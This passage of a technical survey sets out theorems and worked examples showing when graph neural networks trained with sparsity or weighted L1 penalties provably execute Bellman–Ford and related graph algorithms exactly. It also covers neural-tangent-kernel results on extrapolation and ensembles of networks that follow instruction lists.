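The exact construction described earlier needs only S nonzero weights. In each of the first K layers, the message network has two nonzero entries in its first matrix and one in each of the other m − 1 matrices. In all L layers, each of the update network's m matrices has one nonzero entry. Any layers beyond the first K do not use their messages and copy the node's own value. The total is K·(m + 1) + L·m = S.

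The harder part is to show that no accurate network can have fewer nonzero parameters. The single edge of weight 1 gives the lower bound for the update networks. Its two nodes should end at 0 and 1. If the update network of some layer were constant, both nodes would have the same value after that layer, and no later layer could separate them because the two ends of the edge are otherwise symmetric. Every update network must therefore vary with its input, which requires at least one nonzero entry in each of its m matrices, or mL across all layers.

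The proof uses the ladder to constrain the message networks. For K = 2, the ladder has nodes v₀, v₁, v₂ on one side and u₀, u₁, u₂ on the other. Edges along each side have weight 0, and diagonal edges, such as v₀–u₁ and u₀–v₁, have weight 1. The source is v₀, so the two-step distance is 0 at v₂ and 1 at u₂, because any two-step route to u₂ must change sides once.

The nodes v₂ and u₂ have the same two neighbours, v₁ and u₁, and each has one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1. They differ only in which weight belongs to which neighbour. A layer can therefore separate v₂ from u₂ only if it uses both the edge weights and the neighbours' values, and v₁ and u₁ already have different values. At the start only v₀ and u₀ differ, so one such layer is needed to separate v₁ from u₁ and another to separate v₂ from u₂. In general the difference moves up one rung per layer, so K layers have to use both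 edge weights and neighbours' values. Each of these layers needs m + 1 nonzero entries in its message network.

A network that fails either test gives the same output at two nodes whose correct values are 0 and 1. The two errors then add up to at least 1, so the training error is at least 1/N, which is 0.014 in the example. The theorem allows a penalised loss of at most 10·0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.0051, so such a network is excluded even if all its weights are zero. The upper limit on η guarantees this in general, because it keeps the penalty so weak that reducing it cannot make up for a failed test.

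The condition ε < η rules out an eleventh nonzero weight, because a network with 11 has a penalised loss of at least 0.0055, which is also too high. Every network within the tolerance therefore has exactly ten nonzero weights, in the positions that the two tests require, and all its thresholds are zero.

### How the paths fix the remaining factors

With so few nonzero weights, only one number per node survives from each layer to the next, however wide the network is. A layer that uses messages now has the form

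new value = γ · min { ReLU(α·h + τ·w) },

with three factors γ, α and τ that combine the remaining weights. The factors must be positive. If α were negative, the last node of the path with weights 1 and 0 would receive only messages equal to zero, because both of its options have edge weight 0. It would then stay at 0 although its correct value is 1. If τ were negative, the same would happen at the far end of the single edge.

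With positive factors the ReLU has no effect, and the layers can be multiplied out. For K = 2, the output at a node is the smallest value of

A₀·(starting value) + A₁·(first edge weight) + A₂·(second edge weight)

over all two-step routes that end at the node. A route can start anywhere, and it can stay in place for a step at no cost. If A₀, A₁ and A₂ are all 1, this is exactly two Bellman–Ford steps. The factors inside the layers can still vary. The first layer may multiply everything by 4, for example, as long as the second divides by 4.

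The 15 three-edge paths determine these three products. If the first edge has weight a, one later edge has weight b and the other has weight 0, the correct output at the far end is a + b. The network outputs A₀·a + A₁·b if b is on the middle edge and A₀·a + A₂·b if it is on the last. If two paths have the same a, but one has b = 0 and the other has b = 5 on the middle edge, their outputs differ by 5·A₁ and their targets by 5. The training errors add up to at most Nε, or 0.0071, so A₁ is within 0.0071/5, or about 0.0014, of 1. Moving the 5 to the last edge gives the same bound for A₂. Two paths with different values of a and b = 0 put A₀ within 0.0071 of 1.

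The proof needs 2K + 1 values of a because up to 2K of them may be unusable. At any of the K steps, a node on the path might take its value from a placeholder further along instead of from the node before it, and the output at the far end would then not depend on a. Nerem and colleagues show that at most K different outputs can arise this way for a given b. The targets for different values of a are at least 1 apart, so each such output can fit only one of them. For K = 2, this rules out at most two of the five values of a when b = 0, and at most two when b = 5. At least one value therefore works in both cases, and the comparison uses it.

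Every term in the length of a route is now off by a factor between 1 − Nε and 1 + Nε, so the route's length and the smallest length are off by factors in the same range. These limits apply to the products over all K steps, so the errors of the individual steps don't multiply. The proof in the 2025 version ends with 2Nε because it bounds each of the two errors in a comparison separately by Nε. But all N errors add up to at most Nε, so these two do as well, and the smaller figure in the theorem is correct.

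### What happens to a hidden extra term

The cut-off network from the earlier counterexamples outputs the correct distance up to 10 and 10 for everything beyond. A cheap way to build it is to let the last update network compute

ReLU(10 − ReLU(10 − x)),

which is x for distances up to 10 and 10 above that. This needs no additional connections, only two nonzero thresholds. The network fits all 18 training graphs perfectly, because no distance in them exceeds 9. But it has 12 nonzero numbers instead of 10, so its penalised loss is 0.006, and the limit is 0.0051. Nor can it save two weights elsewhere, since the single edge and the ladder make all ten necessary.

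A network without thresholds also processes long and short distances in the same way. If all starting values and edge weights become a hundred times larger, so do all the messages and the output, and the relative error stays the same. Training distances of at most 9 can therefore support a guarantee for distances in the thousands, provided β is large enough. The theorem based on covers, by contrast, needs a fixed range of edge weights.

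The penalty cannot exclude one kind of cut-off, because that cut-off uses only the ten permitted weights. Suppose β is 1,000, A₁ and A₂ are 1, but A₀ is 0.02. A node that starts at the placeholder β can always keep its own value, which the network turns into 0.02 · 1,000 = 20. The network is then correct up to a distance of 20 and outputs 20 for every node further away. If every training graph started with 0 at the source and β everywhere else, graphs with short distances would never reveal the cut-off. The training paths that start one step into the algorithm reveal it, because they contain a node with an ordinary starting value a, which the network would turn into 0.02·a.

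The sparsity penalty rules out functions that are more complicated than the algorithm, while the training paths rule out functions that are equally simple but have the wrong factors.

### The loss as a certificate

The lowest possible penalised loss is exactly η·S. The perfect Bellman–Ford network reaches it, with no training error and S nonzero weights, and by the argument above, no network can go lower. We can calculate S from the number of steps and layers before training, so we can tell how far a measured loss is from the minimum. Training losses are usually harder to interpret because their minimum is unknown.

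A low enough penalised loss therefore certifies that a network generalises. In the example, the lowest possible penalised loss is 0.005, and any network with a loss below 0.0051 on the 18 graphs has a relative error of at most 0.71 per cent on every graph that the theorem covers. Checking the loss requires only a count of the nonzero weights and the errors at 71 nodes, with no large test graph. The guarantee holds whether the network was trained, pruned or set by hand.

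The certificate is sufficient for correctness but not necessary. For example, a correct network can split one unit's work evenly between two units. Its output is the same, but it has more than ten nonzero weights, so it doesn't get the certificate. A loss of 0.006 could therefore come from either a correct network or the cut-off network.

The penalty counts every nonzero weight equally, even one as small as 0.000000001. This is a problem in practice because ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. If all of the roughly 29,000 parameters in the example network are nonzero, the penalty is above 14, even if nearly all of them are negligible. One can set the small weights to zero and measure the loss again. If the loss is low enough, the guarantee applies to the pruned network, whose outputs may differ slightly from the original's.

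### Why more training graphs weaken the bound

Additional training graphs weaken the guarantee in this theorem, although more data normally tightens a statistical guarantee. Nerem and colleagues say that the additional graphs "dilute" the signal from the special graphs. This happens because the training error is an average. An error of 0.5 at one node of the ladder adds 0.007 to the average over 71 nodes. Adding a thousand graphs with 100 nodes each raises N to 100,071, and the same error then adds only 0.000005.

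To guarantee the same relative error of 0.71 per cent, the loss would now have to be within 0.00000007 of its minimum, about 1,400 times closer than before. The penalty would also have to be weaker, with η below 0.0000005, because otherwise removing a weight could reduce the penalty by more than enough to offset a serious error on the ladder.

This depends on how one measures the loss and is no reason to train on fewer graphs. Extra graphs can make training easier, and Nerem and colleagues added some in their experiments for this purpose. The certificate only requires a low penalised loss on the 18 special graphs, so one can train on a larger set without weakening the bound, as long as one then evaluates the loss on those 18 alone.

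### Limits of the theorem

The proof is specific to Bellman–Ford. The ladder works because two routes differ only in their edge weights, and the final step works because a Bellman–Ford output is a minimum over sums. Another algorithm would need its own training graphs and a proof of how many network weights it requires. That count is the most delicate part, because the certificate depends on an exact count. Wittig and colleagues name the restriction to a single algorithm as one of the two main limits of the result.

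The proof also requires minimum aggregation. With a sum or a mean, the perfect network with S weights doesn't exist, and the lowest possible loss is no longer known. The theorem therefore covers only networks whose designers have already built in the minimum, which is half of the Bellman–Ford step.

The number of steps K is also fixed, so finding longer paths requires applying the network repeatedly or training it for a larger K. For K = L = 10 and m = 2, the training set has 234 graphs, S is 50, η must be below 0.0000036, and the tolerance ε must be even smaller.

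The other limit that Wittig and colleagues name is the penalty itself, which counts the nonzero weights. Gradient descent uses the effect of a small change in each weight to find the direction that lowers the loss. But the count stays the same when a weight goes from 0.3 to 0.2, or from 0.2 to 0.001, and drops by one only when the weight reaches exactly zero. The penalty therefore gives gradient descent no information about which weights to shrink.

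In the published abstract, Nerem and colleagues accordingly call the sparsity penalty "a tool for analyzing" algorithmic alignment. In their experiments, they replaced the count with the sum of the weights' absolute values, which does have useful gradients. The theorem doesn't cover that loss, but one can still compute the original loss for the trained network and check it against the limit.

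## A smaller training set with a penalty that gradient descent can use

Wittig and colleagues replace the count of nonzero weights with a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can reduce. With this penalty, they prove a worst-case guarantee for K Bellman–Ford steps that requires only K + 1 training paths. But the theorem in its main form requires edge weights and a value of η that are far too large for practical training, and it covers a narrower class of networks than the theorem with the counting penalty.

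The network has exactly K message-passing layers, one for each step. Every layer contains a message network and an update network, each with m layers of any width, except that the message network must output a single number. The update network receives only the minimum of the messages from the node itself and its neighbours.

### The K + 1 paths

For K = 2, each training path has three nodes, v₀, v₁ and v₂. Both v₁ and v₂ start at the placeholder β. One number in each path equals x, and its position differs between paths.

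| Path | Starting value of v₀ | Edge v₀–v₁ | Edge v₁–v₂ | Correct output at v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | x | 0 | 0 | x |
| P₁ | 0 | x | 0 | x |
| P₂ | 0 | 0 | x | x |

Only v₂ has a label, so the smallest training set has N = 3 labelled nodes. The placeholder β must be at least 2(N + x + 1), so it is more than twice the correct output.

Each path tests one of the products A₀, A₁ and A₂ from the earlier proof, which multiply a route's starting value and its two edge weights. In a network with no thresholds and no negative weights, the output is A₀·x for P₀, A₁·x for P₁ and A₂·x for P₂. The correct output is x in all three cases, so a perfect fit requires all three products to be 1. P₀ is needed because the starting value is 0 in the other two paths, so they do not test A₀.

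Fitting the three paths proves very little without the penalty. A network that outputs x at every node of every graph fits them perfectly, and it needs only one nonzero parameter, a threshold of x in its last layer. The penalty has to be larger for this network than for the correct one.

### The layer-weighted penalty

Write |W| for the sum of the absolute values of all entries in a matrix W. In message-passing layer k, let Mₖ,₁ to Mₖ,ₘ be the matrices of the message network that act on node values, Eₖ the column of its first matrix that acts on the edge weight, and Uₖ,₁ to Uₖ,ₘ the matrices of the update network. The contribution of layer k to the penalty is

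k·|Mₖ,₁| + |Eₖ| + (k+1)·( |Mₖ,₂| + … + |Mₖ,ₘ| ) + (k+1)·( |Uₖ,₁| + … + |Uₖ,ₘ| ).

The full penalty adds up these contributions for k = 1 to K, together with the absolute values of all thresholds. (A remark in the paper gives the later message matrices the factor k, but the definition gives k + 1, and only k + 1 leads to the minimum below.)

Each factor, k or k + 1, is the number of products A₀, A₁, … that contain the matrix. For K = 2 and m = 2, the products are built as follows.

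| Product | Matrices multiplied together | Number of matrices |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | M₁,₁ M₁,₂ U₁,₁ U₁,₂ M₂,₁ M₂,₂ U₂,₁ U₂,₂ | 8 |
| A₁ | E₁ M₁,₂ U₁,₁ U₁,₂ M₂,₁ M₂,₂ U₂,₁ U₂,₂ | 8 |
| A₂ | E₂ M₂,₂ U₂,₁ U₂,₂ | 4 |

The last update matrix, U₂,₂, occurs in all three products, so it enters the penalty three times, while E₂ occurs only in A₂ and enters once.

The exact Bellman–Ford network has a single entry of 1 in each of these matrices and zeros everywhere else, so its penalty is 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. For general K and m, layer k contributes 2m(k + 1), which sums to m(K² + 3K) over all K layers. The exact network has no training error, so its penalised loss is η·m(K² + 3K). When η and x are large enough, no other network has a lower penalised loss.

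This minimum follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. Eight positive numbers with a product of 1 have a sum of at least 8, with equality only if all of them equal 1. Applying the inequality to each row of the table gives a penalty of at least 20 for a network with A₀ = A₁ = A₂ = 1. This bound also holds for wide networks, because no product can exceed the product of the sums |W| in its row.

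If the penalty were an ordinary sum of absolute values, with every factor equal to 1, the exact network with entries of 1 would not minimise it. That network's penalty would be 10, but raising the entries of M₂,₂, U₂,₁ and U₂,₂ to about 1.36 and lowering the others to match would reduce it to about 9.25 without changing the function the network computes. The layer weights remove this advantage of unequal entries, so the proof can treat the three products separately.

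### What the theorem guarantees

In the main text of their paper, Wittig and colleagues state the theorem for an "appropriate choice" of η. The formal version in the appendix gives two conditions:

η ≥ 2K · exp( m(K² + 3K) ) and x ≥ 4mKN·η.

The training set must contain the K + 1 paths, but it can contain other examples as well. If the penalised loss is within ε of its global minimum, for some ε of at most ½, then at every node v of every graph

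| output at v − d(v, K) | ≤ ε · ( d(v, K) + 1 ).

For ε = 0.01 and a true two-step distance of 50, the output lies between 49.49 and 50.51. The graph can have any number of nodes and neighbours, and any non-negative edge weights and starting values. Unlike the counting theorem, this theorem doesn't require the total edge weight to stay below β.

The "+ 1" allows a small error even where the correct answer is 0, because a trained network may keep tiny thresholds that can shift the output by a small constant at any distance.

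### How the paths and the penalty work against each other

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, while the training paths pull the three products towards 1. The proof shows that a network cannot use thresholds or negative weights to avoid this conflict while keeping its loss low.

If a network has A₂ = 0.9 and no thresholds, the message that travels along the path in P₂ arrives as at most 0.9x. The minimum can only make the output smaller, so the error at v₂ is at least 0.1x. This adds at least x/30 to the average over three nodes, or 1.6η at the smallest permitted value, x = 48η. The lower product reduces the penalty by at most 0.4η, which is less than the added error. The same comparison works for A₀ and A₁, where the reduction is at most 0.8η.

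A threshold could hide such an error by adding the missing amount back to the output. A threshold in an early layer can have an especially large effect because all later weights multiply it. Wittig and colleagues show that these weights enlarge the effect by a factor of at most exp(m(K² + 3K)). The condition on η makes the penalty for a threshold at least twice any reduction in training error that the threshold could bring.

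The upper limit on the output along a path depends only on the positive parts of the weights. The negative parts add to the penalty without raising that limit, so negative weights can't make up for a product that is too small.

Putting these comparisons together gives, for a network within ε of the minimum:

- The absolute values of all thresholds add up to at most 2ε/η.
- The absolute values of all negative weights add up to at most ε/η.
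- Each of the products, computed from the positive parts of the weights, is at least 1 − ε/(2mKη).
- The training error is at most 2ε.

The proof also sets an upper limit on the products. It first shows that the output at the end of each training path comes from v₀. If it came from a node that starts at β, it would be close to β or higher, and more than x + N. The error at the path's end node alone would then exceed N, but a training error of at most 2ε limits the total error across all N nodes to N. Since the output follows the path from v₀, a product well above 1 would make it too large.

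On any graph, the output can't be much too high, because the minimum can exceed the message that arrives along the shortest route only by the small effects of thresholds and negative weights. The output can't be much too low either, because it is at least (1 − ε) times the length of the route the network selects, minus ε, and no route is shorter than the K-step distance. This lower bound relies on messages being single numbers.

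### The size of the constants

For K = 2, m = 2 and the smallest training set, with N = 3, the conditions become

η ≥ 4 · exp(20) ≈ 1.9 billion and x ≥ 48η ≈ 93 billion.

The placeholder β then has to be at least 186 billion. The lowest penalised loss is 20η, or about 39 billion, and the theorem applies only if a network's loss is within ½ of that minimum. Neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 4,096 apart, so a loss stored in that format couldn't show whether the network had met the condition. The superfluous weights would have to total less than 0.0000000003.

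Double precision is enough for two steps but not for three. With K = 3, m = 2 and N = 4, η must be at least 2.6 × 10¹⁶, and double-precision numbers near the minimum loss are 128 apart. With K = 10, the theorem needs only 11 paths, compared with 234 graphs for the counting theorem, but the smallest permitted η has 115 digits.

These constants are so large partly because the proof uses convenient estimates. To bound how much later weights can enlarge a threshold, the proof allows the penalty to reach twice its minimum, or 40 in the two-step example. At most eight numbers are multiplied together, and eight positive numbers with a sum of 40 have a product of at most 5⁸ = 390,625. The general formula instead uses exp(20), which is over a thousand times larger. Using 390,625 would lower η to about 1.6 million and x to about 75 million, and accounting for the layer weights would lower both further.

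### Why the earlier theorem needs a small η

For K = 2, the theorem of Nerem and colleagues requires η to be below 0.0007, while this theorem requires it to be above 1.9 billion. The requirements differ because a small threshold adds a different amount to each penalty.

When the penalty counts nonzero parameters, any nonzero threshold, however small, adds the full η to the total loss, so even a weak penalty excludes thresholds. The upper limit on η is needed only so that removing a necessary weight never lowers the total loss.

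With absolute values, a threshold of 0.001 adds only 0.001·η to the penalty, although later weights may greatly multiply its effect on the output. The proof uses a large η to prevent a network from lowering its loss this way. But a larger η also pushes the weights required for the algorithm more strongly toward zero, so x must grow with η to keep them from shrinking.

Both theorems therefore require the penalty to be weak compared with the error that a missing weight causes. For example, on the three paths, a network whose weights are all zero outputs 0 everywhere, so its penalised loss is x, while the exact network's is 20η. If x were below 20η, the zero network would have the lower loss. At x = 48η, its loss is more than twice the exact network's.

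Extra training examples dilute the signal from the paths here too, but the condition on x compensates by requiring a larger x. For example, adding a thousand graphs with 100 labelled nodes each raises N from 3 to 100,003. The error bound stays the same, but the smallest permitted x becomes about 33,000 times larger.

### Removing the exponential

Since thresholds cause the exponential condition, one remedy is to build the network without them. It can still represent Bellman–Ford exactly, because the exact Bellman–Ford network has no thresholds. Wittig and colleagues state a separate theorem for networks without thresholds, which keeps the condition x ≥ 4mKNη but requires only that η be positive. With η = 0.1, the value in their experiments, K = 2 and m = 2 require only x ≥ 4.8. For K = 10 and 11 paths, x = 88 is enough.

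The tolerance ε must be below both ½ and 2ηmK(K + 3). In the two-step example, the second limit is 4, so ½ is the one that matters. The error bound becomes

| output at v − d(v, K) | ≤ C · ε · d(v, K)

for some constant C. The "+ 1" disappears because a network without thresholds always outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0.

The theorem doesn't specify C, although the error bound depends heavily on it. Wittig and colleagues say that the main proof carries over with minor modifications, but they don't write out the modified version. Reusing the main proof's estimate for negative weights unchanged would give a C of about exp(20)/η, or nearly 5 billion for η = 0.1. The exponential would have moved from the training data to the error bound. A sharper estimate should give a much smaller constant, since a network near the minimum has few large weights. Until someone works it out, the theorem gives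 no usable figure for the error of a particular trained network.

Lowering η while keeping the thresholds doesn't work. With η = 0.1 and x = 4.8, the network that outputs 4.8 everywhere fits all three paths, and its single threshold gives it a penalised loss of 0.48, while the correct network has a loss of 2. Minimising the loss would therefore not produce the Bellman–Ford algorithm.

A second remedy keeps the thresholds and includes the set of paths twice, once with weight x and once with weight 2x. If a network outputs A₁·x + b and 2A₁·x + b on the two versions of P₁, where b is the combined effect of the thresholds, then fitting both versions forces A₁ = 1 and b = 0. The constant network also no longer fits the training set. With targets of 4.8 and 9.6, any constant output has an average error of at least 2.4, which is more than the total loss of the correct network.

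Wittig and colleagues outline how this would remove the lower limit on η, again without a full proof. They would first use the doubled paths to show that the training error is at most 2ε and that the thresholds add up to at most ε/η. The rest of the proof would proceed as before. For K = 2, the training set would have six paths instead of three, still far fewer than the 18 graphs of the counting theorem.

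They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for the ordinary sum of absolute values, the standard penalty in practice, though they expect weaker error bounds and harder optimisation.

### Messages with more than one number

The restriction to single-number messages is harder to remove. If messages contain several numbers, the layer takes the minimum of each number separately across neighbours, so the minimums may come from different neighbours. When they do, the update network combines parts of two routes into a distance that is not the length of either.

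For example, suppose the second layer of a two-step network turns a neighbour's value h and an edge weight w into two numbers,

0.75h + 0.25w and 0.25h + 0.75w,

and the update network adds the two minimums. With only one relevant neighbour, the sum is h + w, which is correct. The network therefore fits P₀, P₁ and P₂ perfectly, provided β is at least 3x and the first layer is exact.

The network fails on a node with two neighbours, one with value 10 and an edge of weight 0, the other with value 0 and an edge of weight 10. Both routes have length 10. The first neighbour's message is (7.5, 2.5) and the other's is (2.5, 7.5), so both minimums are 2.5 and the network outputs 5, half the correct distance. Training on paths could not have revealed this error, because a path never contains two routes of this kind.

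Built in the most direct way, this network has a penalty of 26 instead of 20, because two of its matrices need twice the total weight. But the proof doesn't use this difference to limit the error. It assumes single-number messages for the final bounds on the output. Its earlier steps, which limit the thresholds, the negative weights and the training error, also hold for wider messages.

Wittig and colleagues propose adding one more training graph, in which several equally long routes meet. For K = 2, it has seven nodes and three routes from the source s:

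- s–v₀–v₁–v₂, with edge weights x, 0 and 0
- s–p–v₁, with edge weights 0 and x
- s–q–r–v₂, with edge weights 0, 0 and x

The graph starts one step into the algorithm, so s, p and q have the value 0, v₀ has the value x, and the other three nodes have the value β. After one more step, v₁ has the value x and r has the value 0. In the last step, v₂ can then get the correct value, x, either from v₁ over an edge of weight 0 or from r over an edge of weight x. The network with two-number messages, which failed in this same situation, would output x/2 here and have a large training error.

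For general K, the graph has such a choice at each of the nodes v₁ to v_K. Wittig and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that including this graph in the training set restores the guarantee for messages of any fixed width, and that the layer-weighted penalty would then have no advantage over the ordinary sum of absolute values.

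## Proofs that include the training process

The worst-case theorems for Bellman–Ford describe what a network computes once its loss is close to the minimum. They don't show that gradient descent gets the loss that low. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point this out about Nerem and colleagues' result.

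Training can fail from some starting values. Suppose the five-number layer starts at p = q = g = 1, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −20, and is trained on the eight paths from its theorem. The smallest message at any training node is at most 16, so the last ReLU receives at most −4 and outputs 0 at every node. A small change to any of the five numbers leaves every output at 0, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. The training error stays at 6.2, although other values would fit perfectly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers layers with a low error.

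A proof about training has to follow the weights from their random starting values to their final values. This is too complicated for most networks but manageable for extremely wide ones.

### Very wide networks

Suppose gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the error on a training example x′. The step also changes the output at every other input x, by an amount proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = the sum, over all weights, of (slope of the output at x) × (slope of the output at x′),

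where each slope is taken with respect to that weight. The function Θ is called the neural tangent kernel. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network without thresholds, a step that raises the output at one input of length 1 by 1 raises the output at a perpendicular input of length 1 by 1/(2π), or about 0.16.

In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random starting weights, each weight moves so little that Θ stays constant. Write u for the list of outputs on the training examples, y for the list of correct answers and H for the table of kernel values between training examples. With squared error and infinitely small steps, training then follows

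du/dt = −H · (u − y).

If H is positive definite, which means that no combination of the errors is left uncorrected, the training error shrinks exponentially to zero. The final output at a new input x, averaged over the random starting weights, is

f(x) = Θ(x, training inputs) · H⁻¹ · y.

The theory proves that training succeeds and gives a formula for the trained network's output on inputs outside the training set. The formula is a weighted sum of the training labels.

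This theory greatly simplifies training. It assumes an infinitely wide network, which no real network is, and a training loss with no sparsity penalty. It also assumes that the random starting weights fix the features the network can use, so training only decides how to combine them, whereas real networks often learn new features.

### Straight lines far from the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the kernel to prove that, outside the range of its training data, a two-layer ReLU network trained in this way approaches a straight line along every direction away from the origin. At distance t from the origin, the network's slope differs from the slope of that line by at most a constant divided by t.

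They also checked this on ordinary networks of finite width, in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. They fitted straight lines to each network's outputs along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data and extending beyond it by ten times the data's range. More than 96 per cent of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line. A network trained on x² between −1 and 1 can therefore be accurate in that range but badly wrong at x = 10.

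If the correct function is itself linear, the right training data can make the network match it exactly on every input. With d input numbers, 2d examples are enough if they lie along d perpendicular directions and their opposites. Random examples also work in the limit of infinitely many, provided that the distribution they are drawn from covers all directions.

The message network in a Bellman–Ford step must learn a linear function if the aggregation is a minimum, but a non-linear one if it is a sum. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter form of algorithmic alignment, in which the architecture or the input features contain all the non-linear steps and each trained module must learn only a linear function. For shortest paths, it remains a hypothesis that this alignment lets the network extrapolate. The theorem for linear functions doesn't prove it, partly because distances and edge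 weights are never negative, so the training inputs of a message network cover only a quarter of the directions in the plane. In the experiments, restricting some inputs to one sign made the extrapolation error much larger.

### The maximum degree from four small graphs

They did prove the hypothesis for a simpler task, finding the highest degree in a graph. All nodes start with the same value, each node adds up its neighbours' values, and the network takes the maximum over all nodes. The network applies its trained weights before the sum and after the maximum.

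The training graphs have to differ enough from each other. Each graph gives four numbers, and the theorem requires that the resulting lists span all four dimensions. Two rings and two chains are already enough:

| Training graph | Highest degree | Lowest degree | Highest degree × number of nodes with it | Lowest degree × number of nodes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
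| Ring of 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Chain of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chain of 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

An infinitely wide network trained on these four graphs outputs the exact maximum degree of every graph, whatever its size, even though no node in the training graphs has a degree above 2.

Rings alone don't satisfy the condition. About half of the random hidden units have a negative incoming weight, and these units take their largest value at the node with the lowest degree. On rings the highest and lowest degrees are equal, so fitting the training data doesn't favour either one, and the network learns their average. For a star with ten leaves, it outputs 5.5 instead of 10.

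In experiments, networks did worse when trained on rings, ladders or graphs where every node has four neighbours, as the theorem suggests. But they did well after training on complete graphs, which also fail the condition because all their degrees are equal. The theorem doesn't explain that result. It is about a network without ReLU, while the experiments used networks with ReLU.

For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues reported experiments but no proof. On graphs with new sizes, structures and edge weights, networks that used minimum aggregation extrapolated much better than networks that used sums. The error was lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. Xu and colleagues suspected that networks trained on either extreme learn degenerate solutions.

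### An algorithm as a list of instructions

A later approach gets exact results for whole algorithms by training networks on the algorithms' individual rules. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) did this with very wide feedforward networks for binary addition, multiplication and a simple universal machine instruction. They proved that, with high probability, the average of enough such networks carries out these tasks without error. But a feedforward network takes its whole input as one list, so a larger graph would need a larger network. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues solve this by using the same trained networks at every node.

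Each node holds a list of bits, divided into small blocks, with some bits for its own memory and some for messages. An instruction has the form "if this block has this content, set these bits to 1". In every iteration, all instructions whose conditions hold act at once, and any bit that none of them sets becomes 0. Each node then replaces its message bits with the sum of its own and its neighbours' message bits.

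A sum would normally mix the messages up, so the message part has D² + 1 slots, where D is the highest degree allowed. At most D² other nodes lie within two edges of any node, so the nodes can always be numbered from 1 to D² + 1 so that no two nodes within two edges of each other share a number. Each node writes only to the slot with its own number, so the sum copies every message into place.

The training set has one example per instruction, plus some idle examples with a label of zero, and contains no graphs. The input has one position for each instruction, which is 1 if the instruction's condition holds, and the label is the list of bits that the instruction sets. At most one position is 1 in any training example. On a graph, several conditions usually hold at once, so the network has to combine labels that appeared only separately in training.

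This helps the network a great deal, because people write the instructions and a fixed encoder checks which conditions hold. The network only has to learn the effect of each instruction and how to combine them. By contrast, a network trained on example distances has to find the Bellman–Ford step itself.

### One iteration in numbers

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues illustrate the method with six bits, a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂, and three rules that apply for i = 1 and i = 2, which makes six instructions:

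- If aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0, set cᵢ to 1.
- If aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1, set bᵢ to 1.
- If cᵢ = 1, set bᵢ to 1.

Suppose a₁ and c₂ are 1 and the other bits are 0. The top rule applies for i = 1 and the bottom rule for i = 2, so the correct result is c₁ = 1 and b₂ = 1, with zeros elsewhere.

The encoder makes the six training inputs perpendicular to each other, which keeps the kernel formula simple. When two of the six instructions have their conditions met, the formula gives their labels a weight of 0.562 each and the other four labels −0.013 each. The sum of the weighted labels is the average output for each bit.

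| Bit | Instructions that set it | Average output | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | One that matches | 0.562 | 1 |
| b₂ | One that matches, one that doesn't | 0.549 | 1 |
| b₁ | Two that don't match | −0.027 | 0 |
| c₂ | One that doesn't match | −0.013 | 0 |
| a₁, a₂ | None | 0 | 0 |

A threshold function turns positive numbers into 1 and all others into 0, which gives exactly the right bits. The next iteration starts from these bits, so small errors do not build up.

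The method fails if too many instructions set the same bit, since each one that doesn't match pulls the output down slightly. Here it would take more than 40 non-matching instructions to cancel one that matches, but the limit can be much lower in larger problems. In one test on star graphs, the centre had a separate instruction for each incoming slot, all setting the same bit, and it failed to receive its message once the star had nine nodes. Passing the message along a chain of extra bits fixed this, because only a few instructions then set any one bit, but it takes more iterations. Idle training examples also help, because they make the negative weights smaller.

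### Why the method needs many networks

The formula gives the average output over all random starting weights, and a single trained network deviates from this average by chance. In the six-bit example, the output of one infinitely wide network varies around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The average for c₂ is only −0.013, so a single network would get this bit wrong almost half the time.

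Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks reduces the variation. About 560 networks bring the standard deviation down to a third of 0.013, and the chance of an error at c₂ falls to roughly one in a thousand. (Averaging can't settle the sign of a₁ and a₂, whose average is exactly 0. A real program therefore needs an instruction for every bit that it uses, or a threshold slightly above 0.)

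The full proof first shows that the kernel formula gives the right sign for every bit that matters. It then shows that the average of enough networks has the same signs at all nodes and in all iterations, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This probability concerns only the random starting weights. Once an ensemble has the right signs, it is exact on every graph in the class, including graphs that are rare in practice.

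### Which algorithms, and at what cost

The guarantee covers four algorithms in detail. In message flooding, a node sends a message to its neighbours, which pass it on until every node has it. Breadth-first and depth-first search each visit all the nodes in a particular order. In the table, l is the number of bits for each stored number, n is the number of nodes, and d is the diameter, the largest number of edges a message needs to cross to get from one node to another. The table leaves out constant factors.

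| Algorithm | Training examples | Iterations | Most nodes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | l·D² | D²·d | No limit |
| Breadth-first search | l·D³ | n·(l·D + l·d + D²·d) | 2ˡ − 1 |
| Depth-first search | l·D³ | n·D·(l + D²) | 2ˡ − 1 |
| Bellman–Ford | l·D² | n²·(l·D + l·d + D²·d) | 2ˡ − 1 |

For Bellman–Ford, the edge weights must be non-negative whole numbers, and no route without repeated nodes can be longer than 2ˡ − 1. With D = 3 and l = 10, the algorithm takes 6,019 instructions. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 20, the bound on the number of iterations is about 790 million, whereas a network with minimum aggregation needs at most 999 steps. The bound is much larger because this version updates the nodes one after another, relays messages across the graph between updates, and adds and compares numbers bit by bit.

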